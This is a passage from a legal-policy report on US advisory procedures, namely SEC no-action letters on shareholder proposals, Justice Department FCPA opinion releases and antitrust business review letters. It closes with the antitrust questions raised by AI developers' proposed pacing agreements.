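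In 1997, for example, a New York federal court held in *Union of Needletrades v. May Department Stores* that courts owe deference to no-action letters, while acknowledging that the letters do not determine anyone's legal position. The way staff prepare the letters supports Nagy's objection. Staff rely on unverified facts supplied by one interested party, and the people whom a court later holds to the staff's reading usually had no chance to argue against it.

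Lawyers who use the letters can reply that SEC staff know the rules better than most judges do. The SEC's regulation similarly describes staff opinions as those of people "continuously working with the provisions of the statute involved". That expertise is a good reason to read a letter carefully, but not to accept it without examination, so Nagy can accept the point without changing her conclusion. The Supreme Court has since moved toward her position. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), it limited deference on the meaning of an agency's own regulations to interpretations that represent the agency's official position, which SEC staff letters expressly do not.

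### The end of letters on shareholder proposals

Companies also used no-action letters in disputes with their shareholders. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before voting at a meeting. The company may leave the proposal out on any of thirteen grounds, some of them vague. For example, it may exclude a proposal about its ordinary business, but that ground may not cover a proposal on a significant social policy issue.

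Suppose a pension fund that owns shares in the device maker proposes that the company report each year on its hospitality for foreign health officials. The fund is concerned about bribery, but the company considers the proposal a matter of travel budgets. To exclude the proposal under the rule, the company must notify the SEC and the fund at least 80 calendar days before it files its final proxy statement. In the past, it would normally have asked the SEC staff at the same time to agree that it could exclude the proposal, and the fund could have submitted its own arguments. According to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026), courts rarely had to interpret the rule because both sides generally accepted the staff's answer.

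Staff had occasionally declined to answer before. In January 2015, the Division of Corporation Finance, which handles these requests, announced that it would give no opinion that season on one of the grounds because the SEC's chair had ordered a review of it (SEC, *Division of Corporation Finance Will Express No Views*, 2015). From September 2019, the division could decline to state a view on a particular request, and it sometimes answered orally, as the National Law Review's *SEC Staff Announces Rule 14a-8 No-Action Request Process Changes* explains.

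The division went much further on 17 November 2025, when it announced that its staff would stop giving views on almost every ground for exclusion during the 2025–26 proxy season (October to September) (SEC, 2025). It cited a backlog after a long government shutdown, the number of other filings needing prompt attention, and the large body of existing guidance. It also reminded companies that earlier letters were not binding, so a company could reasonably exclude a proposal even if staff had once refused to support the exclusion of a similar one.

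If a company gave an "unqualified representation" that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, staff would still reply that they did not object. They relied solely on that representation and did not consider whether the company was right. The company therefore learned the staff's enforcement intention but nothing new about the law.

The division was still willing to answer requests on one ground, that a proposal is improper under state law, but no company asked. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had recently questioned whether shareholders have a right under Delaware law to vote on non-binding proposals, and the staff thought companies had too little guidance on the point. The staff's approach was roughly the reverse of the IRS's, because they offered to answer the question on which the law was least settled.

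On 14 August 2026, the division stopped issuing any responses under the rule, including the letters based on a company's own representation. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) explains that the division wanted to focus on reviewing companies' filings, some of which the law requires it to review. It has no legal duty to answer requests about shareholder proposals, as the SEC pointed out in 1976. The decision took effect immediately and remains in effect "unless and until the Division announces otherwise". The division that handles investment funds adopted a similar policy.

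| Period | Staff's opinion on whether the company may exclude | Letter based on the company's own representation | Company must notify the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2025 | Usually, on request | No | Yes |
| 17 November 2025 to 13 August 2026 | Only on the state-law ground | Yes, on all other grounds | Yes |
| From 14 August 2026 | No | No | Yes |

### How companies decided for themselves

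*SEC Staff Will No Longer Issue No-Action Guidance* (Diamond, Donahue and Young, 2026), by three lawyers at Paul Hastings, reports an exclusion rate for shareholder proposals of about 22% in the 2025–26 season, compared with 24% the season before. Some investors had expected companies to exclude far more proposals once nobody at the SEC was checking their arguments. The lawyers suggest that companies may have been cautious or afraid of lawsuits, or that most proposals never met the criteria for exclusion.

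Companies' notices to the SEC also changed little. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb examined 80 notices that staff had answered under the new policy by about late January 2026. In 75, the company argued its case at the same length and in the same format as before. Four gave only the ground for exclusion and the rule, although staff had confirmed that this would be enough. Cleary Gottlieb thinks companies may have written the longer notices to satisfy investors and reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors how to vote, had also asked companies to explain exclusions based on ordinary business.

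Companies did change which arguments they used. Ordinary business accounted for more than a third of the grounds they cited in each of the two previous seasons, but its share fell to about 22%. The share of claims that the company had already substantially implemented the proposal rose to nearly 20%, from 11.6% or less. Perhaps companies preferred an argument they could support with their own records to one that depended on what counts as significant social policy. The figures come from early in the season, however, and cover only 103 cited grounds.

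In a speech on 9 July 2026, Atkins called the season "both a turning point and a proof of concept", according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2026). He concluded that companies and shareholders could resolve these disputes efficiently without the staff between them.

The exclusion rate suggests that companies can show restraint without an official answer, but it can't establish whether they read the rule correctly, because nobody at the SEC decided which of the excluded proposals belonged on the ballot. Shareholders may also have filed different proposals, or agreed to withdraw more of them, because they knew the staff would not step in.

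Companies also had more help than most people who face an unclear prohibition. They could consult decades of letters on the same thirteen grounds, and for most of the season they could still get the staff's promise not to object. They had to give their opponent 80 days' notice, so a company with a weak argument could expect a challenge. When the device maker flies health officials to its factory, no opponent receives notice, so an AI agent that chose its own reading of the bribery statute would not face this kind of check.

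The archive of letters will become less useful as it ages. Atkins has already told companies that they may reasonably consider some subjects ordinary business even if those subjects once counted as significant social policy. A company that follows this advice will depart from earlier letters and have no new ones to guide it.

### Taking the question to court

Shareholders filed six lawsuits over exclusions in the 2025–26 season. Atkins described these as a small portion of the excluded proposals, ESG Dive reports. Most exclusions may have been sound, but some shareholders with good claims may also have decided that a vote on a non-binding proposal wasn't worth a federal lawsuit, which costs both sides much more than getting the staff's answer did.

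According to Jones Day, on 22 April 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case against BJ's, one of the six companies, and ordered it not to exclude the proposal. The company put the proposal to a vote, and the case ended. BJ's had decided for itself how the rule applied and had to reverse its decision publicly. A court can therefore rule in time for a shareholders' meeting, although the Wal-Mart ruling came months after the meeting.

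The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of investors, and As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, also sued the SEC in federal court in Washington, D.C. on 19 March 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the complaint, *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the groups argue that the November policy replaced real oversight with a "rubber-stamp process" and that the SEC should have given the public notice and a chance to comment before adopting it. They bring three claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

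The case was still pending in June 2026. Since then, the division has abolished the no-objection letters the complaint centres on, which may leave the court less to decide. The groups' case is also harder to make because staff never had a duty to answer. If the court still rules for them, agencies may find it harder to end an advisory service than to start one.

Shareholder groups and their allies believe that companies have lost something too. Writing for ICCR in January, Zinner, Smith and Roth (2026) said in *Statement Commenting on the SEC's Withdrawal from the No Action Process* that the change deprived both companies and shareholders of "an orderly and time-honored process". Steven Rothstein of Ceres, a sustainability organisation, complained similarly in August about losing a neutral arbiter. Both organisations favour shareholder proposals, so their concern for companies may be partly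 tactical, but a company with a doubtful case has lost a cheap way to get an answer before a judge rules.

The SEC may change the rule. Its regulatory agenda called for a proposal by October 2026, and Gibson Dunn's lawyers think the agency may stop regulating which subjects shareholders can raise. If it does, companies would no longer need to ask the SEC what counts as ordinary business, but they might have to take similar questions to state courts.

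## Justice Department opinions on foreign bribery

Unlike the SEC, the Justice Department has a statutory duty to advise. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) requires it to run a procedure for telling companies whether their conduct conforms to the department's "present enforcement policy" (quoted in Ray). A wrong guess can also have worse consequences here than in a tax or proxy dispute, because people can go to prison for violating the FCPA.

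### What the Act forbids

The FCPA prohibits US companies and citizens, among others, from corruptly giving or offering a foreign official anything of value to help obtain or keep business. The business element also covers payments made while carrying out an existing contract, or to get more favourable tax treatment, according to a House report on the Act's 1988 amendments.

The word "corruptly" therefore has to separate bribes from ordinary hospitality. In *United States v. Kozeny* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a person acts corruptly if he acts voluntarily and intentionally, with an improper motive, meaning to influence the official to misuse his position. A court has to infer that motive from the circumstances, so a company planning a visit has to predict what a prosecutor would infer. An FCPA specialist told Ray that taking a guest to a concert might be permissible, while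 taking one to a highly sought-after performance, such as a Taylor Swift concert, might not.

Companies have a separate defence for "reasonable and bona fide" spending, such as officials' travel and lodging, that directly relates to promoting, demonstrating or explaining a product or service, according to the statutory text in JD Supra's *FCPA Opinion Release Provides Guidance*. This is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to prove that it applies. The Act lets a company fly officials to its factory, but it sets no limit on hotel prices and gives no test for when leisure makes the trip unreasonable.

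### How to ask

Part 80 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules for requesting an opinion. The Department of Justice's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Opinion Procedure* reproduces Part 80 as it stood in 1999. The provisions on the deadline and on whom an opinion binds were still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Attorney General opinion* and *Effect of FCPA Opinion*.

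Only an "issuer" (broadly, a company with securities on US markets) or a "domestic concern" (a US citizen, resident or business) may request an opinion. The requester must also be a party to the transaction, so a trade association could not ask on behalf of its members.

The transaction must be real, and the part the company asks about must be entirely in the future. A company that has already flown officials in, for example, cannot request an opinion on that trip. A company doesn't need a signed contract to make a request, and in most cases it should ask before committing itself.

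The request must include all relevant information, complete copies of the operative documents and details of any oral understandings. The chief executive chooses a senior officer with operational responsibility for the conduct to sign the request and certify that the disclosure is true, correct and complete. The Department may require the chief executive to sign too. It may also investigate the facts independently, whereas SEC staff accept a requester's account.

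The Department must answer within 30 days, but that period starts only when the request is complete. Officials have 30 days to ask for more information, and a new 30-day period for the opinion begins when they receive it. If the company's reply is incomplete, they may ask again, and Part 80 doesn't limit how many times. So even with the deadline, a company has little idea when it will get an answer.

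Part 80 mentions no fee. It rules out oral clearance, so a company may rely only on a written opinion signed by the Attorney General or a designee.

A requester can withdraw before the Department issues its opinion, but the Department may keep the papers and use them "for any governmental purposes". The IRS also keeps withdrawn requests, but the Justice Department office that holds the file can bring criminal charges. The papers are exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Department may publish a release that names the requester and the country and describes the conduct, though it often leaves the names out.

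### The presumption of compliance

Unlike an SEC no-action letter, a favourable opinion requires the court to presume that the approved conduct was lawful if the Department later brings a case under the Act. CustomsMobile's *Rebuttable presumption*, a copy of the regulation checked in February 2026, shows that this rule is still in force.

To rebut the presumption, the Department must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the conduct violated the Act. The court weighs all relevant factors, including whether the company gave accurate and complete information and whether it stayed within the conduct it described. If the device maker disclosed the factory tour but not the sightseeing, the opinion would give it little or no protection.

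The presumption adds little where the government already has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is harder than rebutting the presumption. In a civil case, the government would ordinarily have to meet the preponderance standard anyway. The presumption seems to matter most where the company would otherwise have the burden of proof, as it does with the defence for travel costs. A company with a favourable opinion would no longer have to prove that its spending was reasonable. The Department would instead have to prove that the trip was unlawful.

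An opinion does not bind any agency other than the Justice Department, so the SEC, which brings civil cases against issuers under the same Act, can disagree. An opinion also does not change an issuer's accounting duties, so a company could still break the law by recording an approved payment falsely in its books. Nor does an opinion protect a business partner that did not join the request.

### A cash demand for a ship's crew

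In October 2021, a US-based company asked the Department of Justice whether it could pay $175,000 in cash to free a ship and its crew. The department's *Opinion Procedure Release* 22-01 (2022) describes the events without naming the company or the countries.

The ship was waiting to enter a port in Country B for maintenance. A shipping agent gave the captain the wrong coordinates, so he mistakenly anchored in Country A's waters. Country A's navy jailed him without questioning him or showing papers authorising his arrest, and ordered the crew to stay on board. The captain had serious medical conditions that detention could make much worse.

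A man who claimed to act for the navy then demanded the cash and threatened that the navy would otherwise hold the captain and crew for longer and seize the ship. He refused the company's repeated requests for an invoice or some other formal basis for the payment. The company also asked several US government agencies for help, without success. It suspected that the money would go to individual officials, which would make the payment look much like a bribe.

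The Department answered that it would not bring a case, for two reasons. The company would not be paying corruptly, because its main purpose was to protect the captain and crew from imminent harm. It also would not be paying to obtain or keep business, because it had no current or expected business in Country A. The Department also noted that the company had reported the demand to US officials.

The Department's guide to the Act already stated that a payment made under imminent threat of physical harm does not create liability. But the man had threatened the ship as well as the people, and commercial pressure does not excuse a payment. The Department warned that a company that pays because it fears economic loss "may well" be liable, especially if it does business with the government concerned. The opinion therefore helped this company, which faced a mixed threat, but it gives no assurance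 to a company facing the loss of a contract. The Department also did not say whether the payment was legal in Country A.

The specialist whom Ray interviewed said this company waited eight weeks for a response, possibly because the question was new. But according to the release, the company submitted its request on 19 and 20 October, and the Department sent it questions on the 20th. On 21 October, the Department told the company in a short preliminary opinion that it did not presently intend to take enforcement action over the payment. The company supplied more facts on 19 November and 21 December, and the full opinion followed on 21 January 2022.

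The company therefore had a usable answer within two days and a final one after about 13 weeks. Two-thirds of that time passed before the last facts arrived, and the Department then took 31 days, so the exchange of information explains more of the delay than the novelty of the question does.

Part 80 does not provide for preliminary opinions, so it is uncertain how much legal protection this one gave. The opinion depended entirely on the accuracy of the company's account, and the Department had not finished asking questions. Prosecutors answered almost at once, but they did so because of "highly unusual and exigent circumstances" that few companies could claim.

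### A study visit with sightseeing

The Department of Justice's *Opinion Procedure Release 07-02* (2007) is probably the published opinion closest to the device maker's trip. A US insurance company wanted to host about six junior to mid-level foreign officials for five days of training at its headquarters and a four-hour sightseeing tour of the city. The officials would already be in the United States for a six-week internship with an association of insurance regulators.

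The Department did not intend to act, because the costs were reasonable and directly related to explaining the company's services. It relied on facts that included these:

- the foreign government alone would choose the officials;
- the company had only routine business before their agency, which followed set administrative rules;
- the company would not pay for travel to or from the United States, and domestic flights would be in economy class;
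- it would pay hotels and other providers directly, and reimburse only modest daily expenses against receipts;
- it would not host spouses or relatives;
- any souvenirs would be cheap and carry the company's logo;
- it would give the officials no spending money and arrange no leisure activities beyond the tour.

The Department based its answer on "all of the facts and circumstances" and did not rank them, so a company that meets only six of the seven conditions cannot tell from the release whether the missing one was necessary.

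Two months earlier, in *Opinion Procedure Release* 07-01 (2007), the Department of Justice approved a US company's plan to show a six-person delegation from an Asian government one of its operations sites, even though the company openly hoped to win business in that country. But the delegates had no direct authority over the contracts or licences the company would need, their government paid the international airfare, and the company planned no leisure activities.

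The device maker's plan is riskier than either visit. Health officials may help decide which devices their ministry buys, and the company would pay for their flights and provide a day of sightseeing rather than four hours. An AI agent could compare a proposed trip with the 2007 facts and flag these differences. It could not treat a close match as clearance, because both releases state that they have no binding application to anyone who did not join the request.

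JD Supra reports that the Department confirmed its approach to officials' travel in Release 23-01, which concerned an adoption agency. Ray's specialist found that opinion too general, asking what would happen if things "go south in implementation" and the guests order Dom Pérignon. The Department did not say how closely the agency should supervise its event, because the agency had not asked.

### Why so few companies ask

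The Department published 65 opinions between 1980 and 2023, or about three every two years. Its *Opinion Procedure Releases* lists 43 issued since 1993, and its *Summaries for Opinion and Review Procedure Releases* adds 22 from earlier years. The Department issued none from 2015 to 2019, two in 2023, and apparently none since. In January 2026, the list still ended with Release 23-02, although the Department had last updated it in December 2024. The Department probably received more requests than it published opinions, because companies can withdraw requests and the Department may choose not to publish a release.

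Even so, the Justice Department receives far fewer requests than the IRS. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why FCPA Opinion Procedure Releases Are Broken and How to Fix Them* (2014) calls this puzzling, since Congress created the procedure to help companies, which constantly complain that the Act is unclear.

Delay is one explanation. Ropes & Gray's *Worth the Wait* (2020) describes an investment firm that wanted to pay an entity indirectly owned by a foreign government for genuine services. The firm waited more than nine months for an answer. The Department allowed the payment, largely because the money would go to a government entity and not to an individual official. Hogan Lovells' *The FCPA Advisory Opinion process* also warns that the exchange with the Department can last many months. The reviews of the two 2007 visits were much faster.

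| Release | Question | Time from request to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 07-01 | Officials' visit to an operations site | 25 days |
| 07-02 | Officials' training, with a sightseeing tour | 29 days |
| 20-01 | Fees to an entity owned by a foreign government | Over nine months |
| 22-01 | Cash to free a ship's captain and crew | Two days for a preliminary opinion, about 13 weeks for the full one |

Four opinions are too few to establish a typical wait, but they suggest that the Department can answer within 30 days when a request is simple and complete. The device maker could probably expect a wait closer to those in 2007 if it disclosed everything at the start, though the 2007 opinions are almost 20 years old.

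Exposure may discourage requests more than delay does. Boxer and Giannoglou, in *A Rare FCPA Advisory Opinion from the DOJ*, point out that a company cannot ask anonymously, so asking puts it on the Department's "radar screen". Ray's specialist said that if a company gets approval for an event and something then goes wrong, it could be worse off for having asked.

Sidley's *White Collar* (2022) notes that a company can challenge an unfavourable opinion only by ignoring it and going ahead. A company that did so would already have given prosecutors a certified account of the facts and could hardly claim not to have known of their objection. For most companies, an unfavourable opinion would therefore amount to a ban, even if a court might have read the Act more generously.

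These drawbacks probably affect small and medium-sized companies most, because they are less likely to have lawyers who can assemble the documents and answer several rounds of questions. Congress wanted the opinions to help these companies comply, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First FCPA Advisory Opinion in Six Years*. Ray's specialist thought a company might do better to consult an experienced FCPA law firm.

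The procedure also has defenders. In its guide to the Act, which Clifford Chance (2020) reproduces, the Department encourages companies to use it. NYU's *DOJ Issues First FCPA Advisory Opinion in Six Years* (2020) calls it a valuable tool and claims that companies used it "routinely" until 2014, which overstates its use, since it produced fewer than two opinions a year.

Corporate Compliance Insights' *FCPA Opinion Procedure Releases* makes a better case, using the example of a lawyer who received an opinion in 2013. If he followed it, the Department would be unlikely to investigate and would struggle to show corrupt intent. An unfavorable opinion could have saved him from a costly investigation. This second benefit is easy to overlook because a requester who drops a plan after an unfavorable opinion never learns what it would have led to.

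A published opinion can also benefit other companies and shape their conduct, even though only one company may rely on it. Fox, in *The Opinion Release Papers*, considers the opinions a rich source of information that compliance staff consult too rarely. Ray's specialist said that some had made a noticeable difference, citing one for the oil-services company Halliburton that set the standard for checking a newly acquired business for bribery. Ray dates that opinion to 2002, but the Department lists no release from that year, and the opinion is probably Release 08-02, from 2008.

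### Enforcement policy since 2025

The Department measures conduct against its present enforcement policy, which changed abruptly in 2025. On 10 February, President Trump ordered the Department to pause FCPA enforcement and write new guidance. According to *Pattern or Paranoia* (2026), the stated aim was to stop "excessive, unpredictable" enforcement that made American companies less competitive, although nine of the ten largest FCPA settlements involved foreign companies.

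The pause lasted four months. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) reports that the Department dropped some cases just before trial and the SEC apparently disbanded its specialist unit. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the new guidelines in a memorandum on 9 June 2025 (Drew, Segall and Sawyer, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, they direct prosecutors towards individual wrongdoers, severe misconduct and conduct that affects US interests. Prosecutors should also consider whether they have enough evidence and can investigate efficiently.

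Enforcement continued in 2025, with several trial convictions and the first indictment of a corporation in 15 years, according to Gibson Dunn. The summer edition of Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the Department has kept enforcing the Act in 2026 while trying to dismiss some prominent older cases. The SEC had brought no new FCPA cases in 2026 by mid-July, so the SEC's freedom to disregard a Justice Department opinion matters less for now.

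The winter edition of Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) describes a remark by Blanche that might encourage the device maker. He said that the Department would not stretch the Act to criminalize routine business courtesies, especially when they involve very small amounts. But he did not say what counts as routine or how small the amounts must be, and Part 80 does not let a company rely on a spoken assurance. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) also finds officials' public statements on the Act "sometimes contradictory".

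The guidelines changed how prosecutors choose cases but not the statute. The general time limit for federal criminal charges is five years, so a future administration could bring charges over an October 2026 trip until October 2031. A company that treats the guidelines as permission for a more lavish visit risks prosecution if later prosecutors disagree.

A written opinion would protect the company better than the guidelines do, because the presumption of compliance applies in any later case under the Act, and Part 80 sets no expiry date for it. But the opinion might reveal less about the law than an older one did. If the Department approved a day of sightseeing in 2026, it might have concluded that the trip was lawful or merely that such a small case was no longer a priority. A later prosecutor could use that ambiguity to try to rebut the presumption.

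The change in policy is harder to handle for a company that repeats the same trip every year. Part 80 has no procedure for revoking an opinion, so the company might not hear that a new administration has taken a stricter view. It could request another opinion before the next trip, but that one might be less favourable than the first.

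## Antitrust business review letters

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division also answers companies' questions in advance, though no statute requires it to. Its answer, called a business review letter, states whether the Division currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Most requests concern joint ventures or exchanges of information between competitors.

Suppose the device maker and two rivals learn that attackers could take control of their insulin pumps over Wi-Fi. The companies want to test one another's pumps, share the results and hold back new models until they fix the fault. The plan might save lives, but it is also an agreement between competitors to delay products.

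Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output "per se", without asking what effect they had. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of test can decide the case, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

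A court would very probably judge the joint testing under the rule of reason. The delay is harder to classify, because a court could call it a restriction of output or accept it as a reasonably necessary part of the testing project.

The companies' concern for patients might not help their antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe engineering work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because, under the Sherman Act, competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The pump makers would do better to show that their plan helps competition, for instance because hospitals will buy more pumps if they trust them.

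Companies also have less general guidance than they used to. In 2000, the Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones", such as one for collaborations with no more than 20% of a market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. They have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has urged the agencies to cover cooperation on AI safety in the new guidelines.

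### Filing a request

The U.S. Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* contains the rules for requesting a letter. The practice began with "railroad releases", in which the Division agreed not to start criminal antitrust proceedings. It later stated its intentions about mergers, and then about business conduct generally. The Department issued the regulation in 1968 and last amended it in 1977. Under the regulation, the Department "is not authorized to give advisory opinions to private parties", so the Division states only what it intends to do.

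The pump makers would write to the head of the Division about conduct they had not yet begun. The duty to disclose is much the same as for an opinion on foreign bribery. The Division may also investigate independently, so it could ask hospitals what they think of the plan. It may also refuse to consider the request.

If the Division takes up the request, it usually gives one of three replies:

- it does not presently intend to challenge the conduct;
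- it declines to state its intentions;
- it will sue if the companies go ahead.

The letter normally gives reasons. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) describes a January 2013 letter about a joint venture that would become the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. The Division had "no present intention" to challenge the venture, partly because it did not appear to harm competition. A company planning a similar venture could learn from that reasoning, but a letter applies only to those who joined the request.

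If the Division refused to state its intentions, the pump makers would be worse off, because they would have handed over their documents without getting an answer. They could withdraw their request, but the Division may still keep and use the documents, just as the officials who review requests about bribery law may keep and use those they receive.

The companies also could not keep the request private for long. When the Division replies, it makes both the request and its letter public. Within 30 days it adds the supporting information, which stays public for a year. A requester can ask the Division to delay publishing some of that information, but must show good cause, such as damage to its dealings with customers or competitors.

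### Protection from prosecution

A favourable letter states the Division's intention as of the letter's date, and the Division "remains completely free" to sue later. Requesters do not get the presumption of compliance that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act provides. According to the regulation, however, the Division "has never exercised its right to bring a criminal action" after stating that it did not intend to act, where the requester had fully and truthfully disclosed the conduct.

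The law firm White & Case describes the result as "de facto immunity" from criminal prosecution. This is valuable to the pump makers because an agreement that a court condemns per se can lead to criminal charges. But the Department's statement describes past practice and is not a promise, and the Department last amended the text containing it almost 50 years ago. In *United States v. Grinnell Corporation* (1962), a federal court in Rhode Island held that a present intention not to act is not the same as future immunity.

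### Cost, time and use

The regulation mentions no fee. The Division expects information about each company's importance in the relevant markets, so the pump makers would probably need an economist as well as lawyers. If the lawyers charged $600 an hour and spent 150 hours on the request, their work alone would cost $90,000.

The regulation sets no deadline either. Morrison Foerster reports that the Division generally replied within three to six months. The Division has been much faster in emergencies. In March 2020, it and the FTC committed to resolving requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven calendar days of receiving all the necessary information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* also lists an expedited procedure for hurricanes. The pump makers might get similar treatment if they could persuade officials that patients were in immediate danger, but they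 would have no right to it.

Between 1991 and 2021, the Division issued more than 150 letters, or about five a year. It received fewer than five requests in each year from 2009 to 2019, then issued nine letters in 2020 as companies sought clarity about the pandemic. The increase suggests that some companies will request letters when they urgently need to cooperate and expect a quick answer, though nine is still a small number.

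The programme then went inactive at the start of the Biden administration. On 8 July 2026, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay announced that the Division would restart it and gave companies an "open invitation" to request letters. Morrison Foerster warns that the Division is short of staff and may take longer than six months to respond.

The pump makers could ask the FTC instead. Under 16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4, the Commission gives formal advisory opinions on substantial or novel questions without clear precedent, and on matters of significant public interest. Its staff may answer other requests. A formal opinion protects the requester better than a business review letter. The Commission can rescind the opinion, but will not proceed against a requester who disclosed all the relevant facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped promptly once told of the change. It makes no such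 promise about staff advice. The FTC also ordinarily declines questions that require extensive investigation or testing, which might exclude a dispute about how dangerous the pumps are. Like the Division, it publishes the request and its answer.

### The letter on Wi-Fi patents

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes technical standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. A manufacturer cannot follow such a standard without using inventions covered by other companies' patents, which are known as standard-essential patents. Once the manufacturer has designed its product around the standard, a patent holder could threaten to block sales unless the manufacturer pays a very high royalty. IEEE therefore asks patent holders to promise to license their patents on reasonable terms.

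IEEE wanted to make that promise stricter. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Antitrust Division Issues Supplement to 2015 IEEE Business Review Letter* (2020) quotes the new policy, which barred patent holders who had made the promise from seeking a "Prohibitive Order" (a court order against using the patent) except in listed circumstances. The policy also defined a reasonable rate. Its effect on competition was open to dispute, because it could stop patent holders from exploiting manufacturers who had no alternative but could also let manufacturers use a standards body to push down what they paid inventors.

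IEEE's lawyer requested a business review. Hesse (2015), then acting head of the Division, replied on 2 February 2015 that the Division did not intend to challenge the policy, and IEEE adopted it the same month.

On 10 September 2020, under a different administration, the Division's new head sent IEEE another letter to "supplement, update, and append" the earlier one (Delrahim, 2020). According to O'Melveny's *DOJ Issues Letter Encouraging IEEE to Change Policy on Standard Essential Patents* (2020), the Division urged IEEE to consider making it easier for patent holders to obtain injunctions. In a press release, the U.S. Department of Justice called the 2015 letter outdated and warned that relying on its analysis "could actually harm competition and chill innovation".

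In *The DOJ 2020 Business Review Letter to IEEE*, Kallay (2020) defended this "extraordinary step" partly by arguing that people had systematically misrepresented the 2015 letter. That argument has some merit, because deciding not to sue over a policy is not the same as endorsing it. Kallay also reopened the programme in 2026, so new requesters know that she considers it proper to revise a letter five years later.

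In April 2021, under the Biden administration, the Division restored the 2015 letter and reclassified the 2020 letter as competition advocacy, as MLex's *US DOJ restores 2015 business review letter on IEEE's patent policy* (2021) reports. The Division had attributed its 2020 letter to new court decisions and policy developments. But its next leaders reversed course within seven months, so the change of administration probably explains more than the case law does.

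IEEE, which had requested the letter, fared fairly well. The Division pressed it to change the policy but did not sue it for adopting a policy the Division had reviewed. IEEE later voluntarily eased its restrictions on injunctions, effective January 2023.

Manufacturers that had relied on the letter in licence negotiations were in a weaker position because they had not joined the request, so the letter had never applied to them. A manufacturer negotiating over Wi-Fi patents in late 2020 could have cited the 2015 letter, and the patent holder could have answered with the Division's newer one. By May 2021, the manufacturer would have had the better argument again, although neither the patents nor IEEE's policy had changed.

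### Pacing agreements between AI developers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, that companies should slow the development of their most capable models until safety research catches up. Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators, which requires no agreement with competitors. Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on development, which might include limits on computing power for training. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" to allow this coordination, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports.

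The antitrust risk depends on how developers arrange a pause. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assessed four versions of this scheme under Section 1.

| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
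| Pausing agreement | They contract with one another to pause after a failed test | Considerable, because a court may condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Each contracts with the same auditor and pauses when it reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain, with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law or regulation orders it | None |

Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Amodei's proposal goes further, because limits on training would directly restrict what developers produce.

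Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether a safety motive changes this. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports the view of David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the developers have limited their options by describing slower development as the goal, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence. His advice is sound but incomplete, because a court would look at what the agreement does as well as how the developers describe it, and an agreed limit on computing power would be hard to present as a side effect.

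### Whether any developer has asked

There is no public record of an AI developer requesting a business review letter on pacing. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that on 17 September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, said that any leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A developer could also have filed a request that is not yet known, because the Division makes its file public only when it replies.

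Felstead suggested in 2025 that developers had not requested a letter because the Division might decline to state its intentions, which would leave them more uncertain and afraid of an investigation. A simpler explanation is that the programme had by then been inactive for more than four years, though that explanation has not applied since July 2026.

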